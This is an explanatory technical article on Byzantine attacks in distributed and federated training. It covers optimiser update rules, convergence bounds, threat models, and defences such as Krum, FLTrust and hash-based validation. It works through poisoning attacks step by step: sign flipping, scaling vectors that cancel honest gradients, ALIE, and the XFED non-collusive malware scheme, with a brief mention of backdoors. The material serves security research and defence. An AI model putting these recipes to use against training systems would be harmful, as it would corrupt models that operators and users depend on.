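# Byzantine attacks on distributed model training and how they degrade the convergence of SGD, Adam and RMSProp

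## Distributed training, the optimisers and the Byzantine fault

In distributed training, many machines share the work of fitting one model, and each contributes to every update. In a Byzantine attack, some of these machines contribute false values, whether through malice or malfunction. The harm depends on what they send, how the system combines it with the honest contributions, and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the combined value into a change to the model.

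Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers x that determines how the model responds to an input, to reduce a training loss f(x). The gradient ∇f(x), a vector with one entry per parameter, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves x a small distance in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole data set, so in practice a machine estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch.

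### Data-parallel training

Data parallelism enlarges that sample by spreading it over n machines, the workers. Each worker i holds a complete copy of the model, draws its own mini-batch and computes its own gradient gᵢ. The system then forms the average

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

and uses it to update the model. In one arrangement a central machine, the parameter server, does the averaging: it sends out x, collects n gradients, changes x and starts the next round. The other common arrangement has no server. The workers run an all-reduce, an operation in which they exchange and average their values among themselves until every worker holds the same result. In Distributed Data Parallel, a widely used method, this happens to the gradients at every step before the optimiser acts, as *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025) describes it, and so all copies of the model stay identical.

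In an example from *The Life of a Token* (2026), eight GPUs each process 65,536 tokens (word fragments), for a total of 524,288 tokens per update. *The Big Send-off* (2025) puts the gradient traffic for a one-billion-parameter model at 4 GB per iteration.

A server and an all-reduce compute the same average, but a server holds each worker's vector separately and can compare them, while an all-reduce normally delivers only the mean. Most of the theory of Byzantine attacks assumes a server.

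### The update rules

In the table, gₜ is the vector produced by averaging at step t, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Squares, square roots and divisions act on each entry separately.

| Optimiser | Running quantities | Update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ |
| SGD with momentum | mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ | xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η mₜ |
| AdaGrad | sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + gₜ² | xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ / √sₜ |
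| RMSProp | vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ² | xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ / (√vₜ + ε) |
| Adam | mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ and vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ² | xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε), where m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ) |

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step is proportional to the latest gradient alone. Momentum adds a running average m, which smooths out the noise of single mini-batches and keeps the direction that successive gradients share. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Many implementations use the form mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ instead. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) point out in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this is equivalent to the rule in the table with a step size of η/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 in that form equals 1 in the table's form, so step sizes from different experiments are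 not always comparable.

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam give each parameter its own effective step size. AdaGrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so that parameters with rare or small gradients still move. Since the sum only grows, the steps shrink over time. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average v, which tracks the recent size of each gradient entry. Geoffrey Hinton never formally published RMSProp. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) attributes it to Lecture 6e of his Coursera class and gives weights of 0.9 for the old average and 0.1 for the new squared gradient.

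Adam uses both averages. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) describe m as an estimate of the gradient's mean (its first moment) and v as an estimate of its mean square (its second raw moment). Their defaults were η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still recommends the last three as a starting point for most vision and language models. With these decay rates, m averages over about the last ten steps and v over about the last thousand. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early on, and the hats mark the versions corrected for this.

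If a gradient entry is 4 at Adam's first step, the averages are m = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and v = 0.001 × 16 = 0.016. Bias correction restores them to 4 and 16, so the step is η × 4/√16 = η. An entry of 400 would also give a step of η, whereas SGD's step would be a hundred times as large. Kingma and Ba prove that this invariance to scale holds in general, and show that Adam's step per parameter is approximately bounded by η. A false gradient therefore affects an Adam update through both m and v, and its size matters less than it does for SGD.

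The original RMSProp lacks Adam's bias correction. With β₂ = 0.9 its first step is η/√0.1, about 3.2η, and with β₂ = 0.999 it would be about 32η. Kingma and Ba found that leaving out the correction with β₂ near 1 often made training diverge. Some theoretical work ignores this difference. For example, *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) defines RMSProp as Adam with β₁ = 0.

The same paper describes a flaw in Adam's original theory. Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret, the gap per step between Adam's loss and the loss of the best fixed parameters, shrinks to zero on convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in 2018 that it does not shrink to zero for some sequences of loss functions. Adam can therefore miss the optimum without an attack, so attributing a poor result to an attack requires comparison with an attack-free run of the same optimiser.

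### Convergence without an attacker

Most of the theory uses four terms. Gradient noise is the random sampling error in an honest worker's gradient gᵢ, which equals ∇f(x) on average and has an expected squared distance from it of at most σ². Smoothness limits how fast the gradient can change between points: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any x and y, where L is the smoothness constant. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a saddle point rather than a minimum. An error floor is a level of loss or gradient norm that training under attack cannot go below, however long it runs.

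The loss of a neural network is not convex, meaning that it has no single bowl shape that guarantees a route to the lowest point, so theorists usually settle for a stationary point and measure progress by how small ‖∇f‖² becomes. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, gave a proof for SGD that is short enough to follow. Smoothness bounds the loss after one step. With the average of n independent gradients, whose noise variance is σ²/n, the bound reads

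E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ E f(xₜ) − (η − Lη²/2) E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + Lη²σ²/(2n).

The middle term is the progress that the true gradient buys, and the last term is the damage from noise. For η ≤ 1/L the bracket is at least η/2. Adding up T steps, and writing Δ for the distance between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, gives

average of E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² over T steps ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ²/n.

A larger η shrinks the first term and increases the second. When T is large enough to permit it, η = √(2Δn/(LTσ²)) minimises the bound, which becomes 2σ√(2ΔL/(nT)). This gives the usual convergence rate for distributed SGD, which is of order σ/√(nT).

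The n in that formula is the reason for using many workers. With 2ΔL = 1 and σ = 1, one worker needs 10,000 steps to bring the bound down to 0.02, while sixteen workers need 625. This gain is called linear speedup, and *On the Linear Speedup Analysis of Communication Efficient Momentum SGD* (2019) gives the fall in variance from σ² to σ²/n as the fundamental reason for it. *On the Computation and Communication Complexity of Parallel SGD* (2019) notes that real systems often fall short of linear speedup because the workers also spend time communicating.

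The bound applies to the average over the run, not directly to the final model. With a constant step size, a residue of ηLσ²/n remains in the bound even when every worker is honest. A smaller η and more steps remove this residue, so it is not an error floor in the sense above.

### The Byzantine fault

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes several divisions of an army surrounding an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on one plan, although some of them are traitors. The traitors represent faulty computer components that may send conflicting information to different parts of a system, which is harder to handle than a component that goes silent. Lamport and colleagues proved that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds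 of the total. With unforgeable written messages, they can reach agreement despite any number of traitors.

The term "Byzantine" entered machine learning in 2017, though work on robust distributed learning is a little older (Karimireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Feng, Xu and Mannor). In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) asked how SGD could survive arbitrary behaviour from some workers, and explained why replication, the classical remedy, does not fit. In replication, all machines process the same operations and agree on the outcome. There is no point in having many workers if they all recompute the same gradient, and if they agree only on which update to apply, none of them can check that it came from real data.

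Two months later, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) took up the problem in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They were motivated by federated learning, Google's scheme for training on people's devices without collecting their data, because an outsider can reprogram a phone far more easily than a machine in a guarded data centre. They modelled the faulty machines as colluding and fully informed, and proposed a variant of gradient descent that tolerates them as long as they make up somewhat less than half of the total.

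The limit rises from a third to a half because a trusted server receives one vector from each worker, so a faulty worker cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. In the 1982 setting, a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The learning problem is hard because honest workers also disagree, since each has sampled different data, and an unusual vector is not necessarily a false one.

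A Byzantine fault need not be malicious. The conference version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside deliberate attacks. The theory covers all of these because it treats Byzantine failure as a worst-case model, which *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes as corresponding to omniscient adversaries. A guarantee under that assumption also holds for a faulty memory chip, but an accidental fault will usually do less damage than the theory allows for.

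### Slower convergence, an error floor or divergence

A model with one parameter is enough to distinguish the possible outcomes. Let f(x) = x²/2, so that the gradient is x. If plain gradient descent starts at x = 10 with η = 0.1, each honest step shrinks x by a tenth, and x is below 0.1 after 44 steps.

If Byzantine workers halve the aggregate at every step, convergence is slower: x still approaches zero, but takes 90 steps to reach the same point. If they instead add a constant aggregation error, e = −1, the update uses x − 1, and x settles at 1, where the error cancels the true gradient. This creates an error floor, with the loss stuck at 0.5, and a smaller step size only delays reaching this floor. If they reverse the sign of the aggregate, training diverges, with x growing by 10% per step and passing 1,000 within 50 steps.

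Karimireddy and colleagues analyse SGD with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of a minority of workers, and with worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its own gradients. Their convergence rate is of order σ√((1/n + δ)/T), where σ measures the gradient noise, n is the number of workers, δ is the fraction that are Byzantine and T is the number of steps. With 25 workers, making 5 of them Byzantine raises 1/n + δ from 0.04 to 0.24, so a run needs about six times as many steps for the same bound, ignoring constants. Adding workers at the same Byzantine fraction helps little, since the sum is still 0.204 with 250 workers.

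The guarantee is weaker without worker momentum. For that case, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, derive a bound with one term that shrinks as 1/√T and another, proportional to σ² + ζ², that does not depend on T. Here ζ² measures how far the honest workers' true gradients differ because their data differ. Worker momentum removes σ² from the second term. Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so a tighter proof could not remove the remaining error in either case.

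In simulations, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) found that the estimation error under robust rules fell sharply and then levelled off, at a higher value when a tenth or a fifth of the workers were Byzantine or when the noise had heavy tails. Plain averaging does not prevent the error from growing without limit, since Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector it chooses.

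The literature does not always distinguish divergence from an error floor. Karimireddy and colleagues write in their introduction that an attacker can make any aggregation rule without memory "eventually diverge". Their supporting theorem, for losses with a curvature of at least μ everywhere, gives a remaining loss of order δσ²/μ. This is an error floor, although it rises without limit as μ approaches zero.

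## What the attacker controls, knows and wants

Most theorems about Byzantine training assume the same setup. A trusted server receives one vector from each of n workers, of which a fraction δ = b/n are Byzantine. Honest workers send their mini-batch gradients, and Byzantine workers send any vectors the attacker chooses. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine, and applies an aggregation rule to all n vectors.

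*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) makes the usual assumptions about the attacker. The Byzantine workers know almost everything about the training run, can collude, and make up less than half of all workers, and the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training. Other researchers have changed each of these assumptions, which affects how much damage an attack can do.

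### The number of Byzantine workers

Suppose the gradient has a single entry, and five of ten workers report values near +1 while the other five report values near −1. The true gradient is +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any aggregation rule gives the same answer, which is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. The attacker can make the gap between the two groups as large as it wants, so the possible error has no limit. Observing the workers for longer does not help, because the Byzantine half can behave in every round exactly as honest workers would if the training data were different.

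The symmetry disappears once b is below n/2. If four of ten workers are Byzantine, the server can sort the ten numbers and take the fifth. Only four numbers are false, so at least one honest number is at or below the result and at least one is at or above it. The attacker can still move the result, but only within the range of the honest numbers.

Some rules need a larger margin of honest workers. Krum requires 2b + 2 < n and Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. With 25 workers, Krum tolerates 11 Byzantine workers and Bulyan only 5. Both rules also take b as an input, so their guarantees fail if the operator sets it too low. The defence in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) doesn't need that input, but it still assumes b < n/2, because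 a malicious majority would determine what counts as normal.

The limit applies to the workers in each round. Federated learning often draws a small random group for each round, so Byzantine workers can form a majority of the group even when they are a minority of all workers. If 30 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server draws 10, at least half of the group is Byzantine in about 14% of rounds.

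A server with trusted data can tolerate attackers controlling more than half of the workers, because it has its own evidence about which workers are honest. In FLTrust, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, the server keeps a small clean data set and computes its own update g₀ in each round. It gives each worker a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between that worker's vector and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales all the vectors to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

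Let g₀ = (1, 0), and suppose three honest workers send vectors in that direction while seven Byzantine workers send false ones. If the false vectors point the opposite way, they score zero and the output is exactly g₀. The attacker does better by sending vectors at 60° to g₀. Each then scores 0.5, and the output is about (0.73, 0.47), which keeps 73% of the movement along g₀ and adds a sideways error. Any vector with a positive score has a positive component along g₀, so even a large Byzantine majority cannot reverse the step relative to g₀.

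This moves the weak point to g₀. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 92.0% for FLTrust across eight attacks on the workers' messages, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging and 83.3% for the next best defence. They attribute the result to the server's data, which had the same distribution as the workers' data. A server with less representative data would compute a less reliable g₀. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) object in *XFED* that a trusted data set violates a basic principle of federated learning, under which the server stores no client data. This objection is weak when the training data are public.

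### Knowledge and collusion

An omniscient attacker knows the aggregation rule and sees the honest workers' messages before choosing its false vectors. Even this attacker usually lacks some information. Gorbunov and colleagues, for example, assume that it does not know the honest workers' private keys or the internals of the random number generator, since an attacker who could predict random checks would behave honestly when one was due.

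A weaker attacker sees only the workers it controls. Since every worker holds the whole model, compromising one reveals the parameters. The attacker can estimate the honest mean by computing correct gradients on its b workers and averaging them. If all workers draw from the same data, the variance of this estimate is σ²/b. With five Byzantine workers, the typical error is 0.45σ, less than half the noise in a single honest gradient. The attacker can also estimate the honest spread from these gradients, which is enough for attacks such as ALIE that hide false vectors within that spread. Keeping the honest messages secret therefore gives limited protection unless the workers' data differ.

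An attacker who needs the honest messages must wait for the slowest honest worker, and may then miss the deadline for the round, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*.

Attackers with more knowledge did not always do more damage in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, accuracy without an attack averaged 71.2% across the defences. Sending random noise reduced it to 50.3% and reversing the sign of the gradient reduced it to 54.2%, though neither attack requires information from other workers. ALIE, which uses the mean and spread of the honest workers' gradients, reduced it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small shift that ALIE's standard formula produced on this data set, and they recommend tuning the shift by hand. The comparison therefore reflects the published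 settings, which can do far less damage than an omniscient attacker could.

Whether the Byzantine workers collude is a separate assumption. In most attacks on robust rules, they agree on one false vector, which requires a channel between them. Mouri and colleagues call an attack non-collusive if the Byzantine workers share no information with each other or with a control server while generating their vectors. The definition does not count what each worker knew beforehand, so all of them may run the same malicious program.

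In their attack, XFED, each Byzantine worker first computes its honest update u. It then estimates how far it can deviate without standing out. For each parameter, it takes the median of the changes in the global model so far and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that resists outliers. The length of the resulting vector is μ. The worker sends

u − μ u/‖u‖,

which is its honest update pushed backwards by a distance μ. If u has length 1 and μ = 3, the worker sends an update of length 2 in the opposite direction. Workers with similar data compute similar honest updates, so their false updates also point the same way without any communication.

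Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, a fifth of them Byzantine. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Taking the median of each gradient entry limited the drop to 26.1 points, and FLTrust limited it to 8.8. They also gave the Fang attack access to the aggregation rule and the updates of all the compromised workers, and it lowered accuracy under the median by 34.6 points. The extra information was therefore useful against a robust rule, but XFED reduced plain averaging to chance accuracy without it.

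### Fixed and switching identities

Whether the same workers stay Byzantine throughout training matters because many defences use information from earlier steps. With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, so over a long run a small but persistent bias becomes easier to distinguish from random noise. But if a worker is Byzantine for one step and honest afterwards, the running average it sends still contains the false gradient.

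Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, give several reasons why the set of Byzantine workers might change. Workers join and leave federated training, volunteers' machines suffer intermittent hardware and network failures, and an attacker may alternate between honest and false behaviour to avoid detection. They also say that worker momentum has an effective memory on the order of √T steps, so in a run of T = 10,000 steps, one false gradient can influence a worker's messages for roughly 100 steps.

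Karimireddy and colleagues had shown that convergence is impossible if the Byzantine workers can change in every round. Dorfman and colleagues studied what happens in between. Their method, DynaBRO, shortens the memory by using larger samples in a few randomly chosen rounds. Write G(N) for the robust aggregate when each worker averages N gradients. The noise in the honest messages shrinks as N grows, and with it the room in which an attacker can hide. Each round draws a random number J, which equals j with probability 2⁻ʲ, and the server uses the estimate

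G(1) + 2ᴶ [G(2ᴶ) − G(2ᴶ⁻¹)],

omitting the second term if 2ᴶ exceeds T. On average the factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J. The differences then cancel one another, leaving the value of G for the largest permitted sample. With T = 10,000 that sample is 8,192 gradients per worker, yet a worker computes only about 20 per round on average.

If the set of Byzantine workers changes in at most about √T of the T training steps, DynaBRO nearly matches the best known convergence rate for a fixed set. Beyond that, the bound gets worse in proportion to the number of steps in which the set changes. The threshold is about 100 steps in a run of 10,000, or 1% of the run, and 0.1% in a run of a million. The proof assumes that all workers draw from the same data and that the noise in each gradient is bounded, which is a stronger condition than bounded variance.

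### Points of entry

In the formal model, the attacker can send any vector as a worker's message. Researchers in federated learning call this model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the worker's training data, and the worker correctly computes its gradient from false examples. Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. With classes 0 to 9, the attacker replaces each label y with 9 − y, so a picture of a 3 is labeled 6.

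An attacker who poisons data can send only vectors that some data set would produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with max(x, y), whose derivative with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No training example can make that derivative −50, but a worker the attacker fully controls can report −50. However, data poisoning does not require breaking into the device's software, so it can reach more workers.

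An all-reduce, which has no server, offers further openings. In the version that Gorbunov and colleagues use, the gradient is split into n parts and each worker aggregates one part for everybody. They distinguish four kinds of attack on it:

- In a gradient attack, a Byzantine worker contributes a false gradient but otherwise follows the procedure.
- In an aggregation attack, it returns a wrong result for the part that it aggregates, and other Byzantine workers help to conceal this.
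- In a reputation attack, it falsely accuses an honest worker.
- A protocol violation is any other departure from the procedure, such as refusing to send data in time.

Their countermeasures limit how long an attacker can continue. Before each round of averaging, every worker publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its gradient. Randomly chosen validators then recompute other workers' gradients, which they can do because the training data are public, and report any mismatch. After each report, the remaining workers repeat the calculation and ban the accuser if the accusation was false. With 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine, and one random check per step, a worker that cheats in 100 steps has about a 2% chance of avoiding an honest validator.

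Aggregation attacks require a different test, since no single worker holds all the inputs. Each worker publishes one number calculated from its own gradient, the claimed result and a random direction that nobody knew in advance. If the claimed result is correct, these numbers add up to zero. To handle protocol violations, any worker can have another removed but must leave too. At least one of the two is Byzantine, so an honest majority stays a majority.

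A server-based system is harder to protect if the server itself is Byzantine, because the server can ignore the workers and send out any model. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi et al., 2020) introduced ByzSGD, which replicates the server and tolerates Byzantine machines if they make up less than a third of the servers and less than a third of the workers.

The lower limit comes from allowing messages to take arbitrarily long. Because b of the n senders may never reply, a machine has to act on n − b replies. The missing replies may all belong to slow honest machines, in which case b of the replies it has received are false. An honest majority among the n − b replies therefore requires n − b > 2b, or b < n/3. Replication also multiplies the traffic, which Gorbunov and colleagues consider unsuitable for large models.

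Corrupted values can also enter training when several machines each hold part of one model and exchange intermediate results (activations), or when a faulty chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Both situations occur mainly in language model training.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to prevent convergence, steer training towards a poor model, or plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally unless an input contains a trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker.

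The first two aims are untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants the model to perform worse on inputs in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that a model that could have reached 85% accuracy may settle at 78% to 82% without the service's operator noticing, because there is no reliable benchmark for the best achievable accuracy. A competitor could profit from a gap of that size.

A model can converge normally and still contain a backdoor, so a guarantee that the gradient becomes small does not rule one out. Only the first two aims concern the convergence of SGD, Adam and RMSProp, so the rest of the analysis is limited to them.

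### How realistic is the attacker?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research assumes far too many compromised workers, typically 20% to 50% in studies of untargeted attacks. For federated learning on phones and similar devices, they consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Compromising a quarter of the roughly one billion installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would mean controlling 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at their estimate of $25 per device. An attacker would also have to evade detection and keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app. They add that an insider who could compromise such a large share of devices could probably control the server as well, which the standard threat model rules out.

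They then measured accuracy under plain averaging with what they regard as realistic numbers. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Model poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The data-poisoning results support this, but the model-poisoning results are less reassuring. They call a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, and accuracy on FEMNIST fell by ten points. If 0.01% of workers are compromised, a server that draws 50 workers per round would select a compromised one about once in 200 rounds.

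Their case is stronger for systems with some defence. With existing robust methods, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of the workers were compromised, and limiting the length of each update worked as well as more elaborate rules. But 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list in their 2026 study offer no defence against poisoning.

The worst-case model also covers faults, which is one reply to the realism argument. Gorbunov and colleagues designed their method for volunteers who pool their machines, any of whom can ruin a run by accident. Shejwalkar and colleagues agree that a server cannot distinguish a deliberate untargeted attack from an arbitrary failure. They consider model poisoning unlikely where the workers are a few dozen banks or hospitals, since contracts bind these organisations and professionals maintain their systems.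 Their argument does not cover a defective machine, and one such machine already makes up 6% of a group of 16 workers. Faulty machines do not collude or tailor their vectors to the aggregation rule, so they are a better reason to protect against arbitrary vectors than against the strongest attacks in the literature.

Mouri and colleagues question the cost estimate. Their non-collusive attack needs no control server or synchronised botnet, only malware that spreads and then acts alone on each device. They cite Triada, Stuxnet and Joker as precedents for stealthy malware. This removes the cost of coordination, but infecting enough participants is still difficult. Their main experiments assume that 20% of the workers are malicious.

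Benchmarks published since 2025 do not settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues had all workers take part in every round, which leaves out the random selection that Shejwalkar and colleagues regard as normal for phones. When Zhang's group had each worker send an update after every local step on MNIST, giving the workers different data lowered average accuracy under attack from 71.2% to 47.0% with plain averaging, and from 70.4% to 45.5% with Krum. They found almost no defence that remained robust when the workers' data differed, with FLTrust the main exception.

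Chen and colleagues tested attacks under conditions closer to deployment. They used 100 workers, from which the server drew 10 at random each round, and made between 1% and 10% of the participants malicious. Workers also differed in their data and computing power and had unreliable connections. Many attacks became unstable and depended much more on the data set, and several that had seemed consistently strong lost their effect. Because the practical and idealised settings differed in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer malicious workers.

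Some of their calculations also understate the attacker's chances. They put the probability that an attack lasts five rounds in a row at 0.001%, which is correct for one particular worker with a 10% chance of selection in each round. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 workers has at least one selected in a given round 67% of the time, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time. Their calculation for an attack that needs four malicious workers in the same round supports their case better, because the attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 workers to be 99% sure that four are selected.

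Chen and colleagues used plain averaging without any defence, because most platforms do. The weakness of the attacks in their tests therefore reflects how rarely malicious workers took part and how much conditions varied, and is little evidence that averaging itself is safe.

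## How malicious gradients slow, stall or reverse training under plain averaging

Plain averaging offers no protection against even one Byzantine worker if that worker may send any vector. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every linear rule, meaning every rule that multiplies each worker's vector gᵢ by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds up the results:

F = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ.

Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be the output it wants. It sends

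gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server multiplies this by λₙ, the honest terms cancel, and F = U. In plain averaging, every weight is 1/n. If nine honest workers send numbers that add up to 9, a tenth worker that wants an average of −1 sends −10 − 9 = −19. Weighting each worker by the size of its data set does not help, because the rule is still linear. The server could defeat the attack by setting λₙ to zero, but it would first have to identify the Byzantine worker.

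The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other vectors, but an estimate works almost as well. If the tenth worker uses its own honest gradient in place of each of the other nine, the average misses U by only about 0.95σ. An attacker that only wants to ruin the model does not need to steer the average to a particular vector. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) points out that one infinite value, which a defective machine could also produce by accident, makes the whole sum infinite. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes the same weakness when devices send model parameters instead of gradients.

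Vectors this extreme are easy to spot. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call it trivial for a server to catch a vector that lies much further from the majority than the noise in honest workers' gradients could explain. Plain averaging doesn't make this check, but the attacker often doesn't need extreme vectors.

### Scaled and reversed gradients

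Suppose for now that honest gradients have no noise, and let p be the average of the false vectors. The server computes (1 − δ)∇f + δp, so the aggregation error is

e = δ(p − ∇f).

In a scaling attack, the Byzantine workers send p = −c∇f, the true gradient multiplied by −c. The average becomes (1 − δ(1 + c))∇f, which is the true gradient rescaled and possibly reversed.

The loss f(x) = x²/2 has gradient x. If two of ten workers are Byzantine and each sends −c times the true gradient, the average is (8 − 2c)/10 times the true gradient. The table shows how x changes, starting at 10 with η = 0.1. Without an attack, x falls below 0.1 after 44 steps.

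| c | Average, as a multiple of the true gradient | Factor on x per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.92 | below 0.1 after 56 steps |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.94 | below 0.1 after 75 steps |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.98 | below 0.1 after 228 steps |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | stays at 10 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.02 | about 72 after 100 steps, and growing |

The row c = 0 also covers two workers that send nothing, if the server counts a missing vector as zero, as it does in Blanchard and colleagues' model. At c = 1 the attack cuts each step by 40%, and at c = 4 the false vectors cancel the honest ones. At c = 5 every step multiplies x by 1 + 0.2η, so x diverges. Adam divides the average by its recent size, so it would largely undo the cut at c = 1 but take full-size steps in the wrong direction at c = 5.

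If b of n workers are Byzantine and each sends −c times the mean honest gradient, the average is zero and training stalls when c = (n − b)/b. This multiple is 9 for one Byzantine worker among ten and 99 for one among a hundred. Adding honest workers therefore forces the attacker to send longer vectors, but it does not prevent the attack, because plain averaging accepts vectors of any length.

Researchers use several versions of sign flipping as standard tests. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026), each Byzantine worker sends the negative of its own gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), each one sends the negative of the honest mean, or −5 times that mean in a "strong" version. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* also uses a factor of −5, with a tenth or a fifth of the machines Byzantine. Under plain averaging, this attack would shrink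 each step to 40% of its normal size with a tenth of the machines and reverse it with a fifth.

In the Muon paper's IPM attack, malicious workers send −0.1 times the honest mean. If a fifth of the workers did this, plain averaging would keep 78% of the honest step, compared with 80% if they sent zeros. Such a small multiple makes sense only against robust rules, which may discard longer vectors.

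Li and colleagues tested the attack on plain SGD by training softmax regression, a linear classifier, on MNIST with 20 workers. Each Byzantine worker sent −4 times its own gradient. With four Byzantine workers, the expected average gradient is zero, since (16 − 4 × 4)/20 = 0, but its noise has four times the variance of an average over 20 honest workers, so the model wanders. With eight, the expected average is (12 − 8 × 4)/20 = −1 times the true gradient, so SGD increases the loss as fast as it would normally reduce it. SGD failed in both runs, although Li and colleagues had tuned its step size by hand.

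### A bound for any false vector

Most false vectors do not lie along the true gradient, so the general case needs a bound. Write the update as xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(∇f + e), with the gradient taken at xₜ. Smoothness gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η⟨∇f, ∇f + e⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖∇f + e‖²,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. If η ≤ 1/L, then Lη²/2 is at most η/2. Replacing it with η/2 and multiplying out, the terms that contain both ∇f and e cancel:

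f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f‖² + (η/2)‖e‖².

The true gradient therefore lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖², and the error can take back at most (η/2)‖e‖². Adding up T steps, with Δ again the distance between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, gives

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + average of ‖e‖².

What follows depends on how the error changes as the gradient shrinks. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, assume that ‖e‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + B², where m covers the part of the error that shrinks with the gradient and B the part that does not. For m < 1, this turns the bound into

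average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ (2Δ/(ηT) + B²) / (1 − m).

If B = 0, the right-hand side goes to zero as T grows, so the attack only slows training. If B > 0, it never falls below B²/(1 − m). Ajalloeian and Stich construct errors for which the gradient stays exactly at this level, so a better proof could not lower it. The bound does not guarantee convergence when m ≥ 1.

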